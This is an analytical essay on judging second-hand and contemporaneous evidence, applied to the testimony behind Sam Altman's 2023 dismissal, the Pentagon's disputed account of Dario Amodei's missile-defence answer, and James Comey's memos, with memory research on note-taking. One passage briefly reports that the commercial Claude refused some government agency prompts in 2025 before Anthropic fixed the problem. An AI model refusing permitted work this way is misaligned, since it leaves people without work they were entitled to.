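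Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memo on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records him saying that he got "most or all" of the screenshots from Murati. He confirmed that every screenshot in the section about the safety board came from her. Several of the memo's other claims had also passed through her:

- Safety board: Kwon → Murati → Sutskever → the three directors.
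- Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run: Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive → Murati → Sutskever → the three directors.
- Altman setting Murati against Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, who also left to found Anthropic: Murati → Sutskever → the three directors.

Sutskever had not asked Kwon about the safety board or Lightcap about Y Combinator. He had also written that Brockman was "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe. He had heard this from Murati and had not checked it with Brockman. When asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him and that he "fully believed the information that Mira was giving me". The memo suggested other people the directors might want to talk to, but he never discussed with the directors whether they had.

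OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone to the safety board, and he didn't know. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." At the time he had thought he knew. He said he had learned nothing since that changed his view of Altman, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He said second-hand knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation".

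That is a good rule, but it applies more to some parts of the memo than to others. A screenshot of a message from Kwon would preserve his words no matter how many people forwarded it. Murati and Sutskever could still choose which messages to include, and Sutskever wanted the directors to dismiss Altman, which he had been considering for at least a year. Lightcap's remark about Y Combinator was not preserved in this way. If each person who passed it on had a 90% chance of getting it right, it would have reached the directors intact about 73% of the time, and Lightcap could have been wrong to begin with.

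Sutskever had at least one complaint of his own, testifying that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had seen this as lying, his own lawyer cut the question off.

Only Murati heard what Altman told her about the lawyers. Sutskever's memo and McCauley's testimony repeat her account, so neither would count as a further witness in the calculation used for Lawson's briefing. Kwon is a second witness to what the lawyers thought, if the directors saw his own words. They could easily have learned more by asking him. But Sutskever wanted secrecy because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear", and Altman might soon have heard about a question to Kwon. The fear was reasonable, but secrecy left the directors dependent on one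 executive's records for this part of their case.

### What the directors knew without Murati

McCauley testified about six incidents that contributed to Altman's dismissal. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The lawyer questioning McCauley described each incident, and McCauley mostly just agreed, so words such as "misrepresentation" are the lawyer's.

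| Incident | Best evidence | Does it depend on Murati? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | The directors' own experience | No |
| He was slow to agree on an AI safety expert for the board | Toner's and McCauley's impressions of the talks | No |
| He said that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements | Apparently what he told the directors, compared with the reviews | Probably not |
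| He did not disclose a GPT-4 test in India that lacked a joint safety review | The directors, and a former employee's testimony about the early release | Probably not |
| He falsely said that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | McCauley, who knew what she had said | Probably not |
| He said that the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review | Murati and her screenshots | Yes |

The ChatGPT incident is the best supported, though it involves Altman failing to tell the board something rather than telling it something false. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Toner saying that the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, and she gave the same account in her deposition. She added that this hadn't surprised her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified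 that all its members had voiced "extreme concern". Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies, but an email from Altman telling the board about the launch beforehand would refute both women, and OpenAI has a strong reason to produce one if it exists.

The claim about McCauley's opinion most closely resembles the Kwon episode. In both cases, Altman is supposed to have passed on a third person's view, and that person disagreed with his version. McCauley could testify directly about what she had said, which makes this incident a better test of Altman's reliability than the one that got more attention at the trial. Evidence of what Altman said would have to come from whoever heard him.

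Toner also said that in April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest. According to Toner, Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's position was making communication inside the company difficult. She and Altman agreed by phone that Altman would first talk to D'Angelo about it. She later found out that Altman either never had the conversation or had complained only that D'Angelo's product used Anthropic's models. She was right to leave both possibilities open, since she was relying on another person's report, and D'Angelo could say which was correct.

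The directors learned that Altman legally owned OpenAI's startup fund after people at a dinner asked D'Angelo how it worked. Altman testified that he owned it only temporarily, because anyone with OpenAI equity would have faced a tax problem. That is a reasonable explanation for his ownership, but not for why the board learned of it through a dinner conversation.

None of these witnesses was neutral. In October 2023, after Toner published an article that praised Anthropic, Altman and Sutskever discussed removing her from the board. Sutskever agreed with the idea at one point, but a month later he joined her in dismissing Altman. Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $4 billion, so he risked a great deal of money by unsettling the company. He therefore probably believed his accusations, though that doesn't show that he had checked them.

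### Murati's messages

*OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (The Decoder, 2024) covers Murati's response to a recent New York Times report that she had taken concerns about Altman to the board. Murati, who was still at OpenAI, wrote that former directors were trying to make her a scapegoat, that she had "fought the actions aggressively", and that her relationship with Altman was "strong and productive". Ben's Bites quotes more of her message to staff, in which she said that individual directors had asked her for feedback and that she gave them only what "Sam already knew".

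Sutskever was a director, so Murati's message is literally compatible with his testimony that she gave him most or all of his screenshots. But few of her staff would have guessed from it how much of the board's case came from her. Toner made the same complaint, testifying that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

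Her texts from the weekend after the dismissal add to the confusion. In *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Field (2026) counts 78 messages between her and Altman over 14 hours. She told him the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you", though she had supplied some of those issues herself. She hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this". She was the first to sign the employees' letter, and on Monday morning she told a Microsoft executive that they were close to getting the board to resign.

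Field concluded that this evidence mostly confuses Murati's own story. It makes her account of her role in the dismissal less reliable, but it has much less bearing on whether Altman misreported Kwon's opinion, because someone can think a boss misleads colleagues and also think dismissing him will wreck the company. Murati testified to both. She said OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", that she had wanted Altman to stay, and that her criticism was "completely management related". Because those statements help Altman, and Musk's side was using her as a witness against him, they make her criticism somewhat more believable.

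Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, which gives her a reason to speak badly of Altman now, but her complaints about him began earlier. In a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, she wrote that she often heard conflicting things from him: that a team was failing, and that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. In the passages that Field quotes, she accuses him of causing chaos and giving mixed messages, but not of lying. A year later, Sutskever listed one of her experiences in his memo under a heading that began with "Lying".

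Sutskever also changed sides and signed the petition for Altman's return. He testified that he signed because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, so his reversal is not evidence that he had stopped believing the memo.

### What WilmerHale found

After Altman returned, a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. OpenAI (2023) announced the choice that December. The firm conducted dozens of interviews, including one with Sutskever, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings.

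WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It concluded that the board acted within its discretion but moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed, and Murati testified that nobody could trust it, so people on different sides of the dispute agree that the process was flawed.

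The summary is much less informative about whether Altman misled anyone. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement "accurately recounted" the board's decision and rationales. This means that the directors did dismiss Altman because they thought he had not been candid, but they could have been mistaken. A finding that his conduct did not require his removal doesn't clear him either, since a board may keep a chief executive who has lied. The summary doesn't mention Kwon or the safety board's review of GPT-4 Turbo.

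WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Yet three of McCauley's six incidents concern safety reviews. Both can be true if the directors worried less about whether GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous than about whether they could rely on what Altman told them about such reviews. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reported that Taylor described the matter as "simply a breakdown in trust" and that OpenAI did not publish the full report.

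The public therefore cannot read the interviews, only a summary released by the committee that hired the firm. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. She recalled that Taylor himself mentioned his many connections to Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him. Sutskever said he had no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence, though he was too far removed from the review to judge it. Zilis testified that her biggest worry was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

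D'Angelo's position is some evidence in Altman's favour. He had voted to dismiss Altman and had probably asked for the memo, but he stayed on the board, which unanimously backed Altman after receiving WilmerHale's findings. He may have concluded that the accusations were weaker than they had seemed, or that dismissing Altman again would destroy the company.

### Complaints from people who know each other

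Musk's lawyer cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said Altman was not trustworthy. A pattern like this can help to separate lying from misunderstanding, because repeated errors of the same kind are harder to excuse than garbling a lawyer's opinion once. American courts generally don't let a party use a person's other acts to argue that they acted in character, but Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows such evidence for other purposes, including to show that something was not a mistake.

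Complaints about Altman corroborate each other only if they are about the same thing. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) lists several critics together. The journalist Karen Hao reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei had described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting". Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, said on leaving that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". Leike's complaint is about the company's priorities, and he would have been just as likely to make it if Altman had always told him the truth.

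Some of the complaints also overlap. Sutskever's memo included a complaint about Altman's handling of the Amodeis, and Murati was Sutskever's source for the episode involving Daniela. Counting the Amodeis, Murati and Sutskever as separate witnesses therefore partly counts the same episode more than once. Suppose each complaint is three times as likely if Altman habitually misleads colleagues as if he doesn't. A reader who starts out 50% confident that he does would be 99% confident after four independent complaints, but 90% confident if the four amount to only two independent ones.

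Comparing experiences also changes how people interpret later ones. A director who has just read that Altman lies will probably take the next contradiction as another lie, while a stranger might suspect confusion. Complaints written down before these conversations began, such as Murati's in 2022, are therefore stronger evidence than those that first appeared in or after the autumn of 2023.

Another weakness is that the memo collected examples without counting the times Altman got things right. A chief executive might pass on a hundred colleagues' opinions in a year. If he garbled one in twenty by honest mistake, the chance of at least two errors would be 96%, and someone looking for examples would find them. Sutskever said he wanted to paint a picture from "a large number of small pieces of evidence". To judge that picture, the directors needed to know roughly how often Altman misreported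 someone's opinion. They could have estimated this by picking ten recent cases, regardless of whether anyone had complained, and asking the people concerned.

The direction of the errors may be more informative than their number. If the mistakes were honest, some should have gone against what Altman wanted, for example by making the lawyers sound stricter than they were. His two disputed reports of other people's opinions, one of Kwon's and one of McCauley's, both would have suited a chief executive who wanted to release a model quickly and remove a critic. But people hear what they hope to hear, as Dean did, and nobody compiling complaints would have noted a mistake that inconvenienced Altman.

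Murati testified that Altman told people what they wanted to hear, and that he said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person". This pattern doesn't require a plan to deceive, because someone who does this to avoid conflict may half believe each version while giving it. Colleagues of such a person would be right to distrust any agreeable report of what a third person thinks, but they might still be wrong to call a particular report a lie. With the invented numbers used earlier, even a reader who was certain that Altman was the unscrupulous kind of executive could be only 67% sure that he had lied about Kwon.

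## What Dario Amodei told the Pentagon about missile defence

In February 2026, while US defence officials were still negotiating with Dario Amodei, they told reporters they had asked him whether the Pentagon could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile. They said he answered, roughly, that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false". Most of the evidence about what Altman told his colleagues, by contrast, came out years later, much of it under oath.

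The talks concerned the limits in Anthropic's contract. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei refused, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

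### Six versions of one answer

The story first appeared on the evening of Hegseth's ultimatum. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dated the exchange to early December, about eleven weeks earlier. "People familiar with the administration" said Michael had asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the US and its models could stop them. Amodei supposedly replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources on Anthropic's side said the company had offered an exception for missile defence.

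A senior Pentagon official gave NBC News a milder version, reported in *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*. In this version, the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile, the question was whether Claude's guardrails might block the American response, and "Anthropic officials" had said the Pentagon could call on them to lift the restrictions. The Washington Post then published a third version, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). The Post cited "a defense official", who put the meeting in January and "characterized" Amodei's reply as: You could call us and we'd work it out. The Post did not put the reply in quotation marks.

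Michael told the story under his own name in early March, apparently twice on the same day, to the online magazine Pirate Wires (2026) and on the All-In podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026). He told it again on the Ruthless podcast, and the military blogger CDR Salamander transcribed part of that appearance in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026).

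| Published | Who described the answer | Missile | What Anthropic supposedly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February, Albergotti | People familiar with the administration | Hypersonic | Check with us during the attack |
| 25 February, NBC News | A senior Pentagon official | Intercontinental | You can call on us to lift the restrictions |
| 27 February, Washington Post | A defence official | Intercontinental | Call us and we'd work it out |
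| 6 March, Pirate Wires | Michael | Hypersonic, 90 seconds' warning | Maybe that's an exception, but call every time you need one |
| 6 March, All-In | Michael | Hypersonic | We'll give you an exception; call if you need another |
| 31 August, CDR Salamander | Michael | Hypersonic, two minutes' warning | Call me, we'll work it out |

The disagreement over the date may matter. Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026) reported in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* that Amodei's illness in December helped to delay the talks, and that Michael wrote to him on 14 January to restart them. That would fit a meeting in either early December or late January. Between those dates, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and Michael learned that someone at Anthropic had asked the software company Palantir about Claude's part in the raid. He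 described this as a shock to the Pentagon's leadership. If Amodei spoke in December, Michael may have found his answer more alarming after the raid than when he heard it.

### What the anonymous sources could add

A reader in February had three unnamed accounts from the government's side and couldn't tell how many people had given them. The senior Pentagon official and the defence official could have been the same person. Any of the sources might have been in the room or heard the story from Michael afterwards, and if all three were repeating Michael, their accounts count as only one witness's. Reporters usually know who their sources are, but readers can't tell from a phrase like "familiar with the administration" whether the person heard Amodei speak.

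Anonymous officials also lose little by exaggerating, since the public can't hold it against them. The same applies to the anonymous person on Anthropic's side who told NBC News that the company had agreed to missile defence in December. An Anthropic spokesperson's statement that "every iteration" of the company's proposed contract language would have allowed missile defence was better evidence, because Michael had received the drafts and could have contradicted it by producing one that didn't.

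Once Michael spoke on the record, readers could judge a named witness with direct knowledge. He said that 20 people in the room could confirm his account, which a careful liar would probably avoid saying, but none of them seems to have done so publicly by name. The ones he mentioned, former soldiers who "were about to lose it", were presumably on his side of the table, and contradicting an undersecretary would be risky for anyone who worked for him.

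### The exception that dropped out

Michael's most useful remarks are the ones that help Anthropic. About 44 minutes into the All-In recording, he said that when he raised the hypersonic missile scenario, Anthropic's negotiators answered "okay, we'll give you an exception for that", and then gave him another for drone swarms attacking a base. He complained that he couldn't predict every use of AI for the next 20 years, so no list of exceptions would be long enough.

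Sixteen minutes later one of the hosts, an old Uber colleague of Michael's, imagined another 9/11 in which the Pentagon would have to clear its response with Anthropic. Michael said, "That was literally the comment." But the comment he then reported was "just call me if you need another exception". The word "another" changes the meaning considerably, because if the Pentagon already had its exception for missiles, Amodei was inviting calls about cases nobody had thought of yet. In that case the Pentagon would not have needed to call anyone about a missile.

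The Pirate Wires version falls between the other two: Amodei would "maybe" grant an exception, but the Pentagon would have to call every time. By August the exception was gone, and his whole reply to the question about the missile was "call me". Michael also told the Ruthless hosts that the old contract had forbidden the Pentagon to use AI to defend itself from a missile attack. In March he had given other examples of what the contract forbade, such as planning strikes and moving a satellite, and had mentioned missile defence only as one of his scenarios. Memory research gives reason to expect this drift.

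The two sides could disagree this much without either of them lying. Amodei could have said something like "missile defence is fine, and if you run into something else, call us". Michael, who was angry about having to negotiate exceptions at all, would remember being told to call, while Amodei would remember saying yes to missile defence.

### Why a hypothetical question is risky to answer

An answer about general procedure can sound absurd when applied to a hypothetical emergency. Calling a supplier is a normal way to sort out an unclear contract, but it doesn't help when a warhead is 90 seconds away. It therefore matters whether Michael mentioned the 90 seconds before Amodei answered or only in reply. In the Pirate Wires account, the time limit is part of the question. In the All-In account, Michael raises the urgency after the answer, asking what would happen if the crisis had already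 begun. If that order is right, Amodei was answering an easier question than the one people now associate with his reply.

The question also combined at least three others: whether the contract would permit the use, who would decide about a use the contract didn't mention, and what would happen if Claude itself refused to cooperate. According to NBC News, the officials discussed roughly the third. "Call us" would be a poor answer to the first question but a sensible answer to the third. Something similar had already happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin found that Anthropic worked promptly with its partners and the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic negotiator who had that episode in mind might have meant to offer technical support, while Michael heard a demand for control.

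### How the paraphrase became a quotation

The Post said that the official had characterised the reply this way, but it put the paraphrase in the first person, with "us" and "we'd", so it looked like a direct quotation. Futurism added quotation marks but kept the caveat that this was the source's characterisation. We Got This Covered's *Pentagon accuses Anthropic CEO of a ‘God Complex’* dropped the caveat and wrote that, according to the official, Amodei's response "was" those words. Townhall added "Yikes" but otherwise copied the Post's passage faithfully.

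Each change was small, and all three outlets still mentioned the official. But someone who read only the quoted words would think a reporter had a record of them. Had the Post written that Amodei offered to help if the Pentagon called, there would have been no words to quote.

Michael introduces nearly every line of dialogue with "they're like" or "he's like", which in spoken English often signals an impression of someone's attitude. In a transcript, such impressions look like quotations. He also seems unsure who spoke, since he attributes the same reply to "he" in one telling and "they" in two others. A transcript of a single telling hides that inconsistency.

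Michael's August version contains the phrase "We'll work it out", which is very close to the Post's wording but missing from both of his March accounts of the reply. The match doesn't confirm the Post's report, because Michael may have been the original source of the phrase or may have picked it up from six months of news coverage.

### What Anthropic denied

Reporters directly quoted only two words of Anthropic's denial and paraphrased the rest, so the denial has the same weakness as the accusation. According to Albergotti, Anthropic denied that Amodei had told officials to seek its permission to intercept missiles. NBC News reported that the company denied that officials would have to call "in each missile defense operation". The Post reported a broader denial, that Amodei had not given the response at all.

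The first two are consistent with Amodei having said "call us" about something. They contradict the claim that the Pentagon would need permission to shoot down a missile, but they don't address the wider claim that Anthropic expected to decide on uses outside the agreed terms. That claim is close to what Anthropic was openly asking for, since any contract that forbids two uses gives the supplier a say in whether to relax them.

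After Michael's podcast appearance, Fine Day Radio reported that Anthropic replied by pointing to Amodei's statement of 26 February, which said the company had never "attempted to limit use of our technology in an ad hoc manner". This doesn't settle the matter either, because agreeing to exceptions case by case is different from imposing limits case by case, though the difference might not matter much to a military planner.

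### Weighing an opponent's account

Michael heard Amodei's answer directly, but he had strong reasons to present it unfavourably. Fortune reported that he publicly called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" in the last days of the talks. Negotiators also choose which parts of a negotiation to disclose. Michael has described three months of scenarios, but officials told reporters about the one that made Anthropic look most dangerous, and they did not mention the exception for drone swarms.

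An opponent's account is still evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that Amodei said the Pentagon must check with Anthropic before using Claude against a missile. If there is an 80% chance that officials would report this if he had said it, and a 40% chance if he had said something milder that annoyed them, their report should raise the reader's confidence to 67%. A company would very likely deny such a story either way. If the chance of a denial is 80% when the story is true and 95% when it is false, the denial lowers the reader's confidence only to 63%.

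Michael's admission that Anthropic had granted the exception should lower the reader's estimate much more. If there was a 20% chance he would say this when the claim was true and a 60% chance when it was false, the probability that the claim is true falls to 36%. It shouldn't rise again because he repeated the "call me" story, since the February officials were probably relying on his account.

Another of Michael's statements gives a rough check on how he judged Anthropic's power. Asked on All-In whether Anthropic's staff could interfere with the model the Pentagon used, he said they could, and agreed that they could change its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Judge Lin later found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access once the government had deployed its technology. Michael may have believed what he said, but his error, like the harsher reading of "call me", attributes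 more power to Anthropic.

Accounts of Anthropic's inquiry to Palantir conflict in a similar way, although Michael heard about the inquiry second-hand. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported that Anthropic described it as routine. A Palantir executive took it as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had implied it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail that could stop an operation. Anthropic denied this too.

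### What each side had in writing

By the end of February a neutral reader could fairly conclude that Michael had asked Amodei about a missile and disliked the answer, and that Anthropic was offering to permit missile defence. The reader had no good reason to think Amodei wanted to approve each interception. Written evidence also suggested that his answer had mattered less than the coverage implied. On 9 January Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so no answer about missiles would have preserved Anthropic's two restrictions.

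Court filings later showed that Amodei and Michael had exchanged emails and draft contract terms from 4 December to 4 March. On 15 February, nine days before the story broke, Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost" in the exchange over legal language, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). He was referring to the drafts, but the email shows that he thought the Pentagon was misreading him before he had any public accusation to answer.

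Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, addressed the government's claim that the company had sought the power to approve military operations in a sworn declaration. AIChief quotes her saying that neither she nor any other employee had stated that Anthropic "wanted that kind of role". Her denial deserves more weight than a spokesperson's because she swore to it. But she can't have heard every conversation, and her denial doesn't rule out an offer to take phone calls.

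Judge Lin also explained in the order that the usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. In a real attack, officials could have used Claude first and argued about the contract later, unless the model itself refused. According to Heck's undisputed account of the 24 February meeting, Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power". The Pentagon's fear of a veto is therefore well documented, regardless of what Amodei had said about missiles.

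None of the rulings decided who was right about the phone call. In August Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. A divided appeals court panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and former U.S. officials supported the request in a brief (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). If 20 people were in the room, at least one probably took notes, but nobody seems to have published any.

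## James Comey's memos: what keeping a record settles

Nobody has published notes of what Amodei told Michael, but James Comey, then director of the FBI, wrote down what Donald Trump told him in 2017, usually within hours. Congress, the press and a special prosecutor later read his memos.

### How Comey made his notes

Between 6 January and 11 April 2017, Comey talked with Trump alone nine times, in person or by phone, and wrote memos about seven of the conversations. The Justice Department's internal watchdog later worked out how he had made each memo (DOJ OIG, 2019).

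Comey's first memo recorded a meeting at which he had to tell Trump, then president-elect, about embarrassing and unverified allegations that journalists were about to publish. Comey and senior FBI staff had agreed beforehand that he should write an account straight afterwards. A laptop was waiting in his car outside Trump Tower, and he began typing as the car moved off. He then briefed several colleagues by video link and emailed them the finished text the next day.

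Comey didn't at first intend to record every conversation with Trump. He changed his mind on 27 January, when he arrived at the White House expecting a group dinner and found that he would be eating alone with Trump. That night he wrote a memo on his own laptop. In the morning he made small corrections, printed two copies, initialled and dated them, and deleted the file. He put one copy in his safe at home and gave the other to his chief of staff, who was to show it to the FBI's deputy director and its top lawyer. Comey told DOJ OIG that he had feared Trump would claim Comey had promised him something.

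Comey wrote another memo on 14 February. According to that memo, Trump sent everyone else, including the attorney general, out after a security briefing and said he hoped Comey could see his way clear to "letting [Michael] Flynn go". Flynn had resigned as national security adviser the day before, and the FBI was investigating him.

Comey's memos meet most of the tests that historians apply to a document. He had direct knowledge of the conversations and wrote within a day. Because his chief of staff held copies, he could not have secretly revised the memos in his favor after Trump dismissed him in May. They also contain details that other people could check, such as who left the room on 14 February.

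Comey's purpose in writing the memos is their weak point as evidence. He said he wrote the dinner memo first for himself and only then for the FBI, and he already thought Trump "fundamentally dishonest". Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Trump, argued that notes made at the time can be strong corroboration, as can an account that a witness gives before having a motive to invent one. The column *The Shaky Standing of Mueller's Footnotes* complained that Mueller cited the memos some three dozen times in his volume on obstruction of justice. Mueller's argument rules out resentment over the dismissal as a motive, since Comey wrote the dinner memo in January, before Trump fired him, but it doesn't address his earlier distrust of Trump, which might have coloured what he heard at dinner.

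### What the memos settled

Trump denied asking Comey for loyalty, but Mueller's report for the U.S. Department of Justice stated as fact that Trump had told Comey he needed it. Without Comey's memo of the dinner, Mueller would have had to choose between two men's memories months later, after one had fired the other. But the memo shows only what Comey believed he had heard. Trump hinted on Twitter that he might have "tapes" but later said he had made none, so nobody could check Comey's account against a recording, as Neisser checked Dean's.

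The memos did much less to settle what the words meant. In Comey's account, Trump repeated that he needed loyalty, and Comey told him he would always get honesty from him. Trump said that was what he wanted, "honest loyalty", and Comey replied, "you will get that from me". Comey wrote that they might have understood the phrase differently, and that he had decided not to press the point. He wrote the memo to protect himself against a false claim that he had made a promise, but it records him making one whose meaning is uncertain. A perfect recording would have left the same doubt.

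Trump's remark about Flynn caused a similar problem, since "I hope" can introduce a wish or an instruction. When the Justice Department gave Congress the memos in April 2018, Trump tweeted that they showed "NO OBSTRUCTION", and Republican lawmakers said they proved Comey had never felt obstructed, according to Fox News' *Comey claims FBI does not leak in redacted memos*. Many Democrats, reading the same memos, believed Trump had tried to hold up the investigation.

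Mueller did not decide whether Trump had committed a crime. BuzzFeed News' *Mueller Said He Would Have Exonerated Trump On Obstruction* describes his reasons, which included a Justice Department opinion against indicting a sitting president. That opinion would still have applied if the notes had been better.

The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the memos were official FBI records and that Comey had broken FBI policy by keeping four of them at home after his dismissal, giving copies to his lawyers, and asking a friend to pass the contents of one to a reporter. The FBI later classified six words in the dinner memo, mostly names of countries. The Justice Department declined to prosecute him. But the disclosure apparently achieved what he wanted, because the deputy attorney general appointed Mueller the day after the newspaper story appeared.

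### How much of a conversation notes preserve

When Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) applied memory research to Comey's case, they knew of no experiment on notes like his. They predicted from related studies that the notes would be "incomplete but not errorful". They later tested this prediction with Christopher Jaeger and Melissa Evans, and the four published the results in 2023 as *MEMCONS*, after diplomats' abbreviation for "memorandum of conversation".

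Researchers asked 21 pairs of people to talk. One member of each pair wrote down the conversation shortly afterwards and the other did not. A week later, both told the researchers everything they could remember. Somers (2023) gives the main figures in *Brown-Schmidt’s study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation*.

| Record of the conversation | Share of idea units |
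|---|---|
| Notes written shortly afterwards | 24% |
| Note-taker's memory a week later | 18% |
| Partner's memory a week later | 13% |
| Remembered accurately by both a week later | 4.7% |

The notes were 91% accurate, so about one statement in eleven was wrong. After a week, the partner who had written notes remembered more than the one who hadn't, but the two were equally accurate about what had been said and who had said it.

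Note-takers recalled 46% of what they had written down and only 9% of what they had not. This difference exaggerates how much writing helps memory, because people tend to write down whatever struck them and would have remembered some of it anyway. Overall recall is a better measure, at 18% for note-takers and 13% for their partners. The greater benefit is the notes themselves, which contained nearly twice as much as the partners could recall after a week and will contain just as much in ten years.

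Since three-quarters of a conversation never reaches the notes, a remark's absence from them is only weak evidence that nobody made it. If a leader's remark had a 24% chance of being written down, its absence lowers a reader's belief that the leader made it from 50% to 43%. The absence of a startling remark is stronger evidence, because a note-taker is more likely to record one. If a note-taker would write down a promise to stop training new models 80% of the time, its absence lowers the belief from 50% to 17%.

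Notes also tend to omit what the writer said. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin describe a study of experienced investigators who took "verbatim" notes while interviewing children about possible abuse. The notes almost never added false details, but they left out 25% of the relevant details the children gave and 57% of the investigators' own utterances. As a result, readers often couldn't tell whether a child had volunteered something or answered a question. The mothers in Bruck's study also had trouble remembering this distinction.

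Using a timeline can help people record a conversation. Hope, Gabbert and their colleagues published three experiments on this in 2019. Some witnesses reported a conversation along a vertical timeline, writing each remark on a separate card, while others wrote down what they remembered. In the first experiment, 44 people heard a recording of two bank robbers. In the others, people watched films of gang members talking, and in the last they saw three films over seven days. Those who used the timeline reported more exact words and made fewer mistakes about the order of events. In the two film experiments they were also better at matching remarks to speakers, and their accounts were no less accurate overall. The witnesses were listening to strangers, so the method might help less when people are talking themselves. Still, it would probably have suited Comey's dinner conversation. According to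 Axios' *What's in the Comey memos* (2018), he called it "chaotic", with topics dropped and picked up again, and found it very difficult to recount in order.

### Ways of keeping a record

The simplest practice is to write notes the same day, before talking to anyone else who was there. The writer should record the remarks in order, with the speaker's initials beside each one, and include their own questions. They should put quotation marks only around words they are sure of, and list guesses about what the speaker meant separately. This takes perhaps 20 minutes. If the writer misunderstood the speaker, though, the notes will preserve the misunderstanding and make it look official.

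A follow-up message gives the other person a chance to correct that. Murati's question to Kwon did something similar with a third person, but a listener can also go straight back to the speaker. The funder who dined with the leader of a lab might write the next morning:

> Thank you for dinner. I want to check that I understood one thing, because it affects my funding decision. When I asked about releases, I took you to say that the lab doesn't plan to release a model stronger than the best one already on the market. I understood this as your plan for this year, not a promise, and I think you said it might change if a competitor moved first. I wasn't sure whether it also covers models you train but don't release. Have I got any of this wrong? If the plan changes, would you be willing to tell me? I won't pass this on unless you say I may.

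The message includes the question that prompted the remark and separates the plan from a promise. The funder also admits in it what they don't know, which makes it less likely to give the leader a false memory. The main drawback of sending it is some awkwardness after a friendly evening.

Sending a leader a summary of the conversation to confirm can still fail, most often because nobody answers. Suppose busy leaders ignore 40% of accurate summaries and 30% of inaccurate ones. If the funder was 50% confident in the summary, silence raises that only to 57%, so the funder shouldn't treat it as agreement. A leader's assistant may also reply "Looks right, thanks!" without asking the leader. A correction is the best answer because it shows that somebody read the message.

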